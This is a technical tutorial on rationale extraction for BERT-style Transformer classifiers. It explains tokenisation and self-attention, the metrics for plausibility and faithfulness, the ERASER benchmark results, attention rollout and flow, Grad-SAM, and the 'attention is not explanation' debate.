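# Rationale Extraction from BERT and Other Transformer Language Models

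## What is a rationale, and how does BERT process a text?

Rationale extraction is the task of finding the part of a text that accounts for what a language model predicted about it. The task is usually text classification, in which a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, for example, or a clinical trial report by whether the treatment worked. The model outputs a label and a probability, but no reason. A rationale offers a reason in the form of a subset of the input's words or sentences. For the review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", labelled positive, an obvious candidate is "acting is superb". *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) calls this an extractive rationale. Here, "rationale" does not cover free-text explanations, which need not use any of the input's words.

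Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) define the task formally in *UNIREX*. The input is a text of *n* tokens, which are the whole words or pieces of words that a model processes. The model predicts a class for the text. Extraction then gives each token a score for how strongly it influenced the model towards that class, and converts the scores into zeros and ones, where a one puts the token in the rationale. The predicted class can be wrong, so a misclassified review has a rationale too, and someone debugging the model may care most about that one.

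Methods for doing this fall into two families. Methods in the first family score the input tokens of a classifier that has already been trained. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the predicted probability would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Others delete or mask tokens one at a time and measure how much the probability changes, which typically takes one extra run of the model per token. Neither approach changes the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) call such explanations post hoc because they come after the prediction.

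The second family of methods builds the rationale into the model. In a select-then-predict model, a selector chooses some of the tokens as the rationale, and a predictor, which is meant to receive only those tokens, produces the label. If the predictor never receives "thin", it cannot have used that word. But the predictor also loses access to the rest of the text, and the selector is hard to train with ordinary gradient methods because each token is either kept or dropped. Chan and colleagues note that such models typically do worse at the task than a classifier that reads the whole text. A select-then-predict model also explains only its own predictions, whereas scoring methods explain a model that someone already has.

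### One sentence through BERT

Both families depend on what happens inside the model, which in most of the work discussed here is BERT or a close variant. BERT is a Transformer, a type of neural network that relates all the words of a text to one another at once. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it in two sizes. The figures below are for the smaller one, BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

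A text first becomes tokens. BERT uses a scheme called WordPiece with a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words have an entry of their own, and the scheme breaks rarer ones into pieces: "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the two hash signs show that the piece continues a word. The nine words of the review are all common, so each should come out as a single token. BERT then puts a special token, [CLS], in front of the text and another, [SEP], at the end, which makes eleven positions:

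[CLS] the plot is thin but the acting is superb [SEP]

Each position starts as a list of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors. These represent the token, its place in the sequence, and the segment it belongs to. The segment vector distinguishes the two texts when BERT processes a pair, such as a question and a passage. The two occurrences of "the" share a token vector but have different position vectors, so they enter the network as different lists.

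These lists then pass through twelve layers of identical design, and the list at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden vector. Every layer begins with self-attention, the operation by which one position draws on the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

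*Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices with one row per position, so eleven rows here. The layer computes each matrix by multiplying the same hidden vectors by a different learned matrix. A position's row in *Q* is its query, its row in *K* is its key and its row in *V* is its value. The number *d* is the length of a query or a key, 64 in BERT-base, and *K*<sup>T</sup> is *K* with rows and columns exchanged.

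The product *QK*<sup>T</sup> is therefore an 11 by 11 grid containing the dot product of every query with every key. An entry is large when one position's query matches another's key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each entry, then divides each result by its row's total, so that each row becomes eleven positive attention weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by *V* gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors.

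Suppose, for example, that [CLS] could attend only to "superb" and "thin", with scaled dot products of 2 and 0. The attention weights would be *e*²/(*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 1/(*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.12, so the output for [CLS] would be 0.88 times the value vector of "superb" plus 0.12 times that of "thin".

The division by √*d* is meant to help training. A dot product sums *d* terms, so it tends to get larger as *d* grows, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. In BERT-base, the divisor is 8.

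Each layer runs twelve of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head outputs 64 numbers per position. The layer joins the twelve outputs back into 768 numbers per position and multiplies them by another learned matrix. With twelve heads in each of twelve layers, there are 144 grids of attention weights. For the eleven positions of the review, the grids are each 11 by 11 and contain 17,424 weights in total. To get a single score per word, someone has to choose which weights to use and how to combine them.

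The layer adds the output of self-attention to the hidden vector that came in, then rescales the sum, a step called layer normalisation. The addition is called a residual connection, and it carries the earlier vector at "superb" forward directly, even if that position gives itself little attention weight. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth non-linear function called GELU, and shrinks the result back to 768. A second residual connection and normalisation follow. "Superb" can therefore affect the vectors at other positions only through self-attention, which in BERT works in both directions along the sentence, so the first "the" can draw on "superb", eight words later.

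After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the vector at [CLS], called *C*. It multiplies *C* by a matrix *W*, which has one row of 768 numbers per class, and applies softmax to the result, softmax(*CW*<sup>T</sup>), to get a probability for each class. With two classes, positive and negative, *W* has 1,536 numbers. These are the only new weights a sentiment classifier needs. The rest come from pre-training, in which Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles and to predict whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning on labelled reviews then adjusts all the weights together.

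The final vectors at the other ten positions are not used to predict the label. The word "superb" can therefore affect the predicted probability only by influencing the [CLS] vector through attention, either directly or through other positions, in one or more of the twelve layers.

BERT can also process at most 512 tokens at a time, including [CLS] and [SEP], because it learned no position vectors beyond that. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length, since the grid has a row and a column for every position. Full documents often exceed the limit. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of human-annotated rationales, includes film reviews that average 774 tokens and medical articles that average 4,761. When a document is too long, the paper's models start a new BERT sequence at position 0 and join the parts with a recurrent network on top,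 which reads its input in order and carries a state forward. For the very long documents, they use older, context-free word vectors instead of BERT.

### From token scores to a rationale

Suppose a scoring method produced the following scores for the review. The scores and the annotator's marks in the bottom row are both invented.

| | the | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
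| Token score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Annotator | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A negative score means that the word counted against the label, as we might expect "thin" to do. The table leaves out [CLS] and [SEP] because they are not part of the text and so cannot belong to a rationale, though a method may well give them scores.

The most common way to turn scores into a rationale is to keep the top *k* per cent of tokens. With nine tokens and *k* = 20, this gives 1.8, which rounds up to two, so the rationale is "acting" and "superb". Other rules keep every token above a fixed score or pick the contiguous stretch with the highest total. The choice of rule can change the rationale. Here the three best tokens are "but", "acting" and "superb", while the best stretch of three is "acting is superb", which reads much better but includes "is", a word with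 almost no score.

Someone also has to choose the rationale's length. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Mihaila (2026) did the same in *Learning to Explain* when turning the scores of older methods into rationales, which gave 3 tokens for sentences from film reviews, 9 for hateful social media posts and 15 for ungrammatical sentences. Many sentences have fewer than 15 tokens, and the procedure marks these in full.

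People mark whole words, but BERT scores pieces, so the scores for a split word's pieces must be combined. *DePass* (2025), which presents a method for tracing a prediction back through a Transformer, gives an example in which the model reads "Catalonia" as "Catal" and "onia", and notes that scores may disperse across such pieces. Two ways of combining the scores are common. Mihaila gives a word the maximum of its pieces' scores, while *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them. It uses SHAP values, which divide the gap between the model's output and a baseline output among the tokens, so adding the pieces' scores preserves the total.

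The two rules can produce different rationales from the same scores. If "flight" has 0.30 and "##less" 0.25 (again invented), the word "flightless" gets 0.55 by addition and 0.30 by the maximum. A neighbouring word with 0.40 would rank below it under addition but above it under the maximum. When the scores are all positive, addition favours words that break into many pieces, which tend to be rare. The maximum has no such bias, but it discards part of the score that the method assigned. The sum seems the more natural choice for scores that are supposed to add up to a meaningful total. For scores that only rank tokens, neither rule is clearly better, but a comparison between methods should at least use the same rule throughout.

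### Plausible to people, faithful to the model

A rationale can be good in two senses. Its plausibility is the degree to which it agrees with what people would mark, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it shows what the model relied on. Suppose reviewers in the training data who write "but" usually end on a kind word, and a classifier has learned to treat "but" alone as evidence for a positive label. For that classifier, "acting is superb" would be a plausible but unfaithful rationale. The word "but" would be a faithful rationale, though people would not find it plausible.

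Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If it is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell what the model relied on would not need the explanation. Finally, they want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model did.

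Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, given texts on which people have marked their own rationales. Token-level F1 compares the two sets of tokens. Let *TP* be the number of tokens in both the extracted and the human rationale, *FP* the number only in the extracted one and *FN* the number only in the human one. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

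If the extracted rationale is "acting", "superb" and the annotator's is "acting is superb", then *TP* = 2, *FP* = 0 and *FN* = 1. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80.

F1 depends heavily on the length of the rationale. On the ungrammatical sentences, where the cut-off was 15 tokens, Mihaila reports several methods with a recall of 1.000 and a precision of about 0.21, which is roughly what a method would get by marking every token. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require a fixed length. It is computed by lowering a threshold from the highest token score to the lowest, recording precision and recall at each step, and taking the area under the resulting curve. A method therefore does well if it gives its highest scores to the tokens that people marked. In the table, the annotator's three words rank first, second and fifth. Precision is 1, 1 and 3/5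 as the threshold reaches each of these words, and the usual stepwise calculation averages these values to 0.87.

For faithfulness there is no answer key. Lyu and colleagues find no established consensus on how to measure it. The two most popular measures, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed on the basis of earlier work, test a rationale by deleting text. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text *x*, *p*(*x* \ *r*) for the probability of the same class once the rationale *r* is gone, and *p*(*r*) for its probability on the rationale alone. Then

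$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

In this example, again with invented numbers, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review. Removing the rationale leaves "the plot is thin but the is" and lowers the probability to 0.55. With only the rationale, "acting superb", the probability is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

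High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's predicted probability for the label fell when the rationale was removed. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because the measure is how much that probability drops when only the rationale is kept. Either can be negative if the model becomes more confident after the cut. A rationale can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. If a review praises the acting twice, one of the compliments may be enough for the label by itself, which gives a sufficiency near zero, but removing it changes little because the other compliment remains, so comprehensiveness is low. One reason to doubt both measures is that they require the model to classify fragments like "the plot is thin but the is", which are unlike anything in its training data.

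Researchers usually don't apply these tests to select-then-predict models. DeYoung and colleagues treat these models as faithful by construction, because the predictor uses only the selected text, and report only how well their rationales agree with human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, argue that interpretability by design is only a claim, and that models said to have it must pass the same tests as post hoc methods.

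A single pair of values still depends on where the rationale was cut off. To reduce that dependence, DeYoung and colleagues average over several lengths and call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For comprehensiveness it is

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl(p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k)\bigr)$$

where |*B*| is the number of lengths tried and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the rationale at the *k*-th of them. The version for sufficiency puts *p*(*r<sub>k</sub>*) in place of *p*(*x* \ *r<sub>k</sub>*). The term for *k* = 0 is most naturally read as an empty rationale, which contributes nothing to comprehensiveness. If removing the best one, two and four words of the review lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, the average would be (0 + 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.40)/4 ≈ 0.24.

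Published AOPC values are not always comparable, because they are computed over different rationale lengths. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. That suits documents of several hundred tokens, but in a nine-word review the first three steps are each less than one word. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a software library for comparing explanation methods on Transformers, goes from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 and first discards every token with a negative score. That rule would keep "thin" out of the rationale at any length. AOPC values also depend on the classifier, so DeYoung and colleagues report the values for a random ordering of the tokens as well. On the film reviews these were 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, and a scoring method has to improve on them for its rationales to be useful.

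## Why does most rationale extraction now use Transformer models?

Rationale extraction in its present form began before BERT, with recurrent networks. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a model that could find rationales by itself, so they trained a selector and a predictor together, using only the labels that an ordinary classifier would learn from. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) traces rationales back to 2007, when researchers used human-marked passages to make a text classifier more accurate rather than to explain it.

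Their selector has two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and the other backwards. At each word, it joins the two networks' states and converts them into a probability of keeping that word. Training favours short, connected selections from which the predictor can still predict the label.

The data were about 1.5 million beer reviews that rated appearance, smell, palate and other aspects separately. Annotators had marked which aspect each sentence describes in about 1,000 of them, so Lei and colleagues could check whether the selected words came from the right sentences. For appearance, 96.3 per cent of the selected words did, compared with 80.6 per cent for a model that chose words by attention weight. The corresponding figures were 95.1 and 88.4 per cent for smell, and 80.2 and 65.3 per cent for palate. The test is lenient because any word from the right sentence counts as correct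 and there is no penalty for leaving words out.

### The ERASER results

The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020, is a convenient marker for the move to BERT. Earlier papers had differed in their data and measures. ERASER brought together seven existing datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average tokens |
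|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a trial report says a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question, from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
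| CoS-E | which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 28 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

The marked evidence consists of whole sentences in most of the longer texts, but of phrases in the film reviews. Some of the original annotators had marked only part of the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all of it in some of the test documents. Medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes per article to do this.

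They then tried three kinds of model that make a hard selection, meaning that each piece of text is either included or excluded. Two are pipelines in which one model learns from the human marks to recognise evidence, and a second model predicts the label from that evidence alone. The recurrent pipeline uses GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, for both steps, while the BERT pipeline uses BERT for both. The third model follows Lei and colleagues in training the selector and predictor together, and it can select any tokens. The version shown here also learns from the human marks. The first number in each cell is the task score (accuracy for CoS-E, F1 averaged over the classes for the rest), and the second is the token F1 of the rationales.

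| Dataset | Recurrent pipeline | BERT pipeline | Lei-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.471 / 0.123 | 0.708 / 0.468 | 0.461 / 0.000 |
| BoolQ | 0.411 / 0.127 | 0.544 / 0.134 | 0.381 / 0.000 |
| FEVER | 0.691 / 0.523 | 0.877 / 0.812 | 0.719 / 0.234 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.750 / 0.139 | 0.860 / 0.145 | 0.914 / 0.285 |
| MultiRC | 0.614 / 0.140 | 0.633 / 0.412 | 0.655 / 0.456 |
| CoS-E | not run | 0.344 / 0.519 | 0.477 / 0.331 |
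| e-SNLI | not run | 0.733 / 0.701 | 0.917 / 0.692 |

The BERT pipeline beat the recurrent one on both task score and token F1 on all five datasets where both ran. The gains were large on FEVER and Evidence Inference. But a better classifier did not always come with better rationales. On BoolQ and Movie Reviews, the task score rose by more than 0.10 while token F1 rose by less than 0.01. The BERT pipeline's token F1 of 0.134 on BoolQ is far below the 0.617 that individual annotators reached when DeYoung and colleagues compared them with the majority.

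On the last four datasets in the table, the Lei-style model also used BERT, with a recurrent layer on top, so the last column should not be read as a second comparison between recurrent networks and Transformers. On the other three, computing limits forced DeYoung and colleagues to give it older, context-free word vectors. On Movie Reviews, the BERT pipeline trailed the Lei-style model, which also used BERT. The pipeline could select only whole sentences there, which is a poor fit for evidence that annotators marked as phrases, and DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this restriction may also have lowered its accuracy.

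Replacing a GRU with a pre-trained Transformer helped, but even the comparison between the two pipelines doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-attention. BERT was already pre-trained, whereas the GRUs started with only pre-trained word vectors. On Evidence Inference, the BERT pipeline used SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers.

### Reasons for the change

Rationale extraction now mostly uses Transformers mainly because they are accurate. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) note that models like BERT dominate the benchmarks for language understanding, which creates a need to explain those models in particular. They score the tokens of trained BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa classifiers (RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT). They leave select-then-predict models out of the comparison because they want to explain a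 given classifier rather than build a new one. That aim leaves no choice of architecture. For example, if a hospital sorts its reports with BERT, a rationale from a GRU would not explain the hospital's model.

The other reasons are mostly about convenience. BERT produces one vector per token, so a selector needs only a small scoring layer on top, such as the single linear layer that Chan and colleagues use. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral language, also scores each token vector and adds a penalty when neighbouring tokens get very different probabilities. But recurrent networks produce a vector per token too, and the selector of Lei and colleagues worked the same way. BERT's advantage is that its vectors already contain a good deal of information about language, which probably matters most when labelled data are scarce, as in Movie Reviews, with only 1,600 training examples. However,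 a token's vector is useful for explanation only if it still mainly reflects that token, and self-attention doesn't guarantee this.

One pre-trained model can also serve as both selector and predictor. Chan and colleagues tried two separate Transformers as well as a single shared one with two output layers, which produces the label and the token scores in one run. They argue that sharing can also make rationales more faithful, because the selector has better access to information about how the predictor works, but this access doesn't ensure that the scores reflect that information. Sharing doesn't require a Transformer, either. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) includes experiments with FR, an earlier method whose selector and predictor share one network built from GRUs.

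Transformers also appeal to researchers because they already compute attention weights, which can be exported with little extra computation. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the attention-based BertViz and exBERT among its tools for BERT. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) takes the tokens with the most attention from [CLS] as the rationale. ERASER's comparison of attention with other token scores had already given reason to doubt that these weights explain anything. Attention was also in use before the Transformer, as the baseline that Lei and colleagues beat.

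Shared data and software also led researchers to use Transformers. DeYoung and colleagues published their code along with the datasets, and they used a copy of BERT that anyone can download. Two groups can therefore test their methods on the same model and know that any difference in scores comes from the methods. This convenience is not evidence that a Transformer's rationales are more faithful.

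### How far the claim holds

It is surprisingly hard to show that most recent work uses Transformers. Gurrapu and colleagues survey 33 papers up to early 2022. Their table of reading-comprehension papers runs from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in 2017 to T5 and BERT in 2021, but it has only five entries. Palikhe and colleagues list BERT as the model for all eight of their encoder-only Transformer methods, but their survey covers only Transformers, so it cannot show what share of all the work uses them.

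The answer also depends on what counts as rationale extraction. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) reserves the term for models designed to produce a rationale along with their output, as Lei and colleagues did. Chan and colleagues also include methods that score the tokens of a finished classifier. Under this wider definition, most rationale extraction does seem to use Transformers, because most classifiers that people want explained are now Transformers. This is less certain under the narrower definition. Recent papers such as *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) are explicitly about Transformers or pre-trained models, but others still use recurrent networks for their main results.

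*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* uses GRUs for its main text experiments, on beer and hotel reviews, and BERT only in an additional test on the beer reviews. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) also chose GRUs in *Breaking Free from MMI*, because some methods become highly sensitive to training settings when BERT replaces the GRU, and the group lacked the computing power to tune them all. Running them untuned would have been unfair to the older methods. BERT selectors have also often chosen worse rationales than small recurrent ones. Shared benchmarks help keep GRUs in use, since nearly all earlier work on select-then-predict models reports results on the beer reviews, and new methods have to be compared with those results.

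Liu and colleagues also have a different aim. They want to find the part of a text that bears on its label, whatever model is used later, and they suggest that such rationales could be used to clean training data. A small network may be good enough for that. The accuracy argument for Transformers applies when the goal is to explain a Transformer, but it is much weaker when the goal is to learn about the data.

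### What encoders are used for now

Researchers call BERT and its relatives encoders because they turn a text into vectors instead of continuing it. (In the older papers, "encoder" can also mean the predictor, as in Lei and colleagues, or the selector, as in DeYoung and colleagues.) The best-known language models today are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Encoders remain common where the output is a label or a search result. *moBERTo* (2026), which adapts a recent encoder to Portuguese, describes them as the backbone of many language-processing systems, though its developers have an interest in promoting encoders.

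*NeoMME* (2026) reports a controlled comparison from the Ettin project, which trained encoders and decoders of matching shape on the same data in the same order. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generation. This suggests that encoders are the better choice for classification on a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that a small encoder beats a much larger decoder, because the models matched in size.

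The encoder is now often a successor to BERT. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens at once instead of BERT's 512. It handles short texts twice as fast as DeBERTaV3, a strong encoder from 2021. Its base version was the first encoder to beat DeBERTaV3-base on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish encoder, describes ModernBERT as the usual basis for models of particular languages and mentions a multilingual version, mmBERT, that covers more than 1,800 languages. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) adapts the design to medical literature and clinical notes.

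The longer input clearly helps rationale extraction, since the average Evidence Inference article, which was too long for the BERT classifiers of 2019, should now fit in a single pass. But the attention weights are harder to read. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that the base version has 22 layers of 12 heads each, which produce 264 grids of attention weights per text, compared with 144 for BERT-base. Some layers use local attention, in which each position can draw only on its neighbours, so in those layers [CLS] gives no weight to distant words, even if they matter to the prediction.

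Some classifiers don't rely on [CLS]. *EpiLens* (2026) uses ModernBERT as a baseline for classifying epidemiology papers and averages the final vectors of all the tokens before predicting a label. Every token then contributes directly to the prediction, so the attention weights from [CLS] are no longer the obvious place to look for a rationale.

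## Can attention weights be read as a rationale?

A row of attention weights resembles a set of token scores, because it has one positive number per position. In a BERT classifier, the obvious row is the one for [CLS] in the last layer, since the classifier predicts the label from that position's vector. The simplest procedure averages this row over the twelve heads, drops the entries for [CLS] and [SEP], and keeps the words with the highest averages as the rationale.

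Averaging weights across heads loses information because the heads behave differently. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, cite earlier work in which some BERT heads attended to a position at a fixed distance and others followed a particular grammatical relation. A more serious problem is that the last layer's weights apply to hidden vectors, not words. After eleven layers, the vector at "plot" contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on that position may reflect "superb" more than "plot".

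### Tracing attention back to the words

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace the final [CLS] vector back to the input using only attention weights.

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a vector that comes from another position. The proportion that travels along one path through the layers is then the product of the weights on that path, and a token's score is the sum over all the paths that connect it to the final [CLS]. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices together computes this sum. But the product leaves out the residual connections. To allow for them, Abnar and Zuidema average each layer's weights over its heads to get a matrix *W<sub>l</sub>*, and then average that with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

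$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I,\qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The [CLS] row of *R* contains the token scores.

This example uses a model with two layers and three positions, in the order [CLS], "superb", "plot". The weights are invented, and the zeros stand for very small numbers, since softmax never outputs exactly zero.

| | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
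| Layer 1, superb | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1, plot | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.45, 0.55) |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |

Only the [CLS] row matters in layer 2, because the classifier ignores the other positions. Multiplying it by the layer 1 matrix gives

- [CLS]: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.48
- superb: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.295
- plot: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.225

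Raw attention from the last layer ranks "plot" first, by 0.6 to 0.2. Rollout ranks "superb" first, because the position of "plot" had drawn heavily on "superb" in layer 1. Allowing for the residual connection greatly changes the size of the gap. Without this allowance, "superb" would get 0.78 and "plot" 0.10. Rollout always gives the residual connection a weight of one half, which is assumed for convenience rather than measured from the model.

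Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and finds the largest amount that could pass between the final [CLS] and a given token. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "superb", the three paths carry 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.5. For "plot", they carry 0.1, 0 and 0.3, a total of 0.4. Flow handles each token separately, so its scores need not add up to 1. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads scores more evenly over the most attended tokens than rollout does. Flow is also much slower. They estimate that doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 16 for flow, compared with 4 for rollout.

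To test the methods, they trained a small Transformer, with six layers of eight heads, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared this ranking with each method's ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the last layer, the average correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlation for raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer but fell to 0.10 in the second, as we would expect if mixing between positions is the problem.

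The correlations were much weaker for a BERT-style sentiment classifier. Abnar and Zuidema ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences from film reviews and compared attention with gradients instead of word replacement. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation across sentences, which was about 0.2. The switch to gradients can't explain most of the drop, because the three methods still reached 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 against gradients on the small grammar model. Rollout seems to work well on a shallow model when one word in each sentence decides the answer, but that is little reason to trust it on BERT.

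Rollout also leaves out much of the computation, including the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a study of Transformers that predict numbers, therefore treats it as a summary of how attention passes information along, not an exact account of how the hidden vectors change. Rollout also does not take the predicted class into account. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, but it applies to text too. In the review from earlier, "thin" and "superb" could both get high rollout scores, and the scores would not show that "thin" counts against the positive label while "superb" counts for it.

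### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Gradients can supply the missing link to the class. Let *s* be the model's output score for the predicted class before the final softmax. The gradients here are those of *s* with respect to the attention weights, not the token vectors. Grad-SAM, a method by Barkan and colleagues that Eggen and colleagues build on, multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages over all *L* layers and *H* heads:

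$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_{lh}\circ\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial s}{\partial W_{lh}}\right)$$

The circle means that the matrices are multiplied entry by entry. Suppose that "plot" has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, while "superb" has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 1.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.30, so "superb" ranks higher even though its attention weight is smaller. Without the zeroing step, each product would estimate how much that weight contributes to the class score, assuming the score changes linearly as the weight falls to zero. This is a rough approximation for a network with many non-linear steps. Another drawback is that zeroing the negative gradients removes evidence against the label from the scores.

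Eggen and colleagues treat the words as players in a cooperative game. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a group's payoff, over the groups it could join. The payoff is usually the classifier's output with only the group's words visible, so the method has to run the classifier on many partial texts. They compute the payoff from *M* instead, which takes one forward and one backward pass. They try three payoffs. The first adds up the entries of the [CLS] row for the words in the group, the second adds up the entries between every pair of words in the group, and the third does the same but keeps only the larger of the two entries for each pair.

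The [CLS] version is less novel than it sounds because, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge, it only returns the entries it started with, up to a scaling factor. If the entry for "superb" is 0.30, adding "superb" raises the payoff of every group by 0.30, so its average contribution is also 0.30. Game theory adds more in the version with the larger entries, but the number of groups in that version doubles with every extra word, and Eggen and colleagues computed exact values only for sentences of at most 15 tokens.

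### The dispute over "explanation"

The best-known debate about attention began in 2019 with models that had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The network produces one state per word, the attention layer takes a weighted average of those states, and the classifier uses that average.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the attention weights in such models give faithful explanations, that is, whether the heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and that very different weights should lead to different predictions.

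To test whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs. Between attention and leave-one-out, it was about 0.30. On posts about hockey or baseball, neither average was above 0.14. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This may be their most useful result, because it suggests that the low agreement comes from mixing words before the attention layer.

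They then changed the attention weights in trained models. Shuffling them at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while moving the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. They found such alternatives for a large number of texts. An exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction.

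Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the true importance of a word, and that the many irrelevant words in a text may lower τ. But gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention. Noise alone would not explain this difference.

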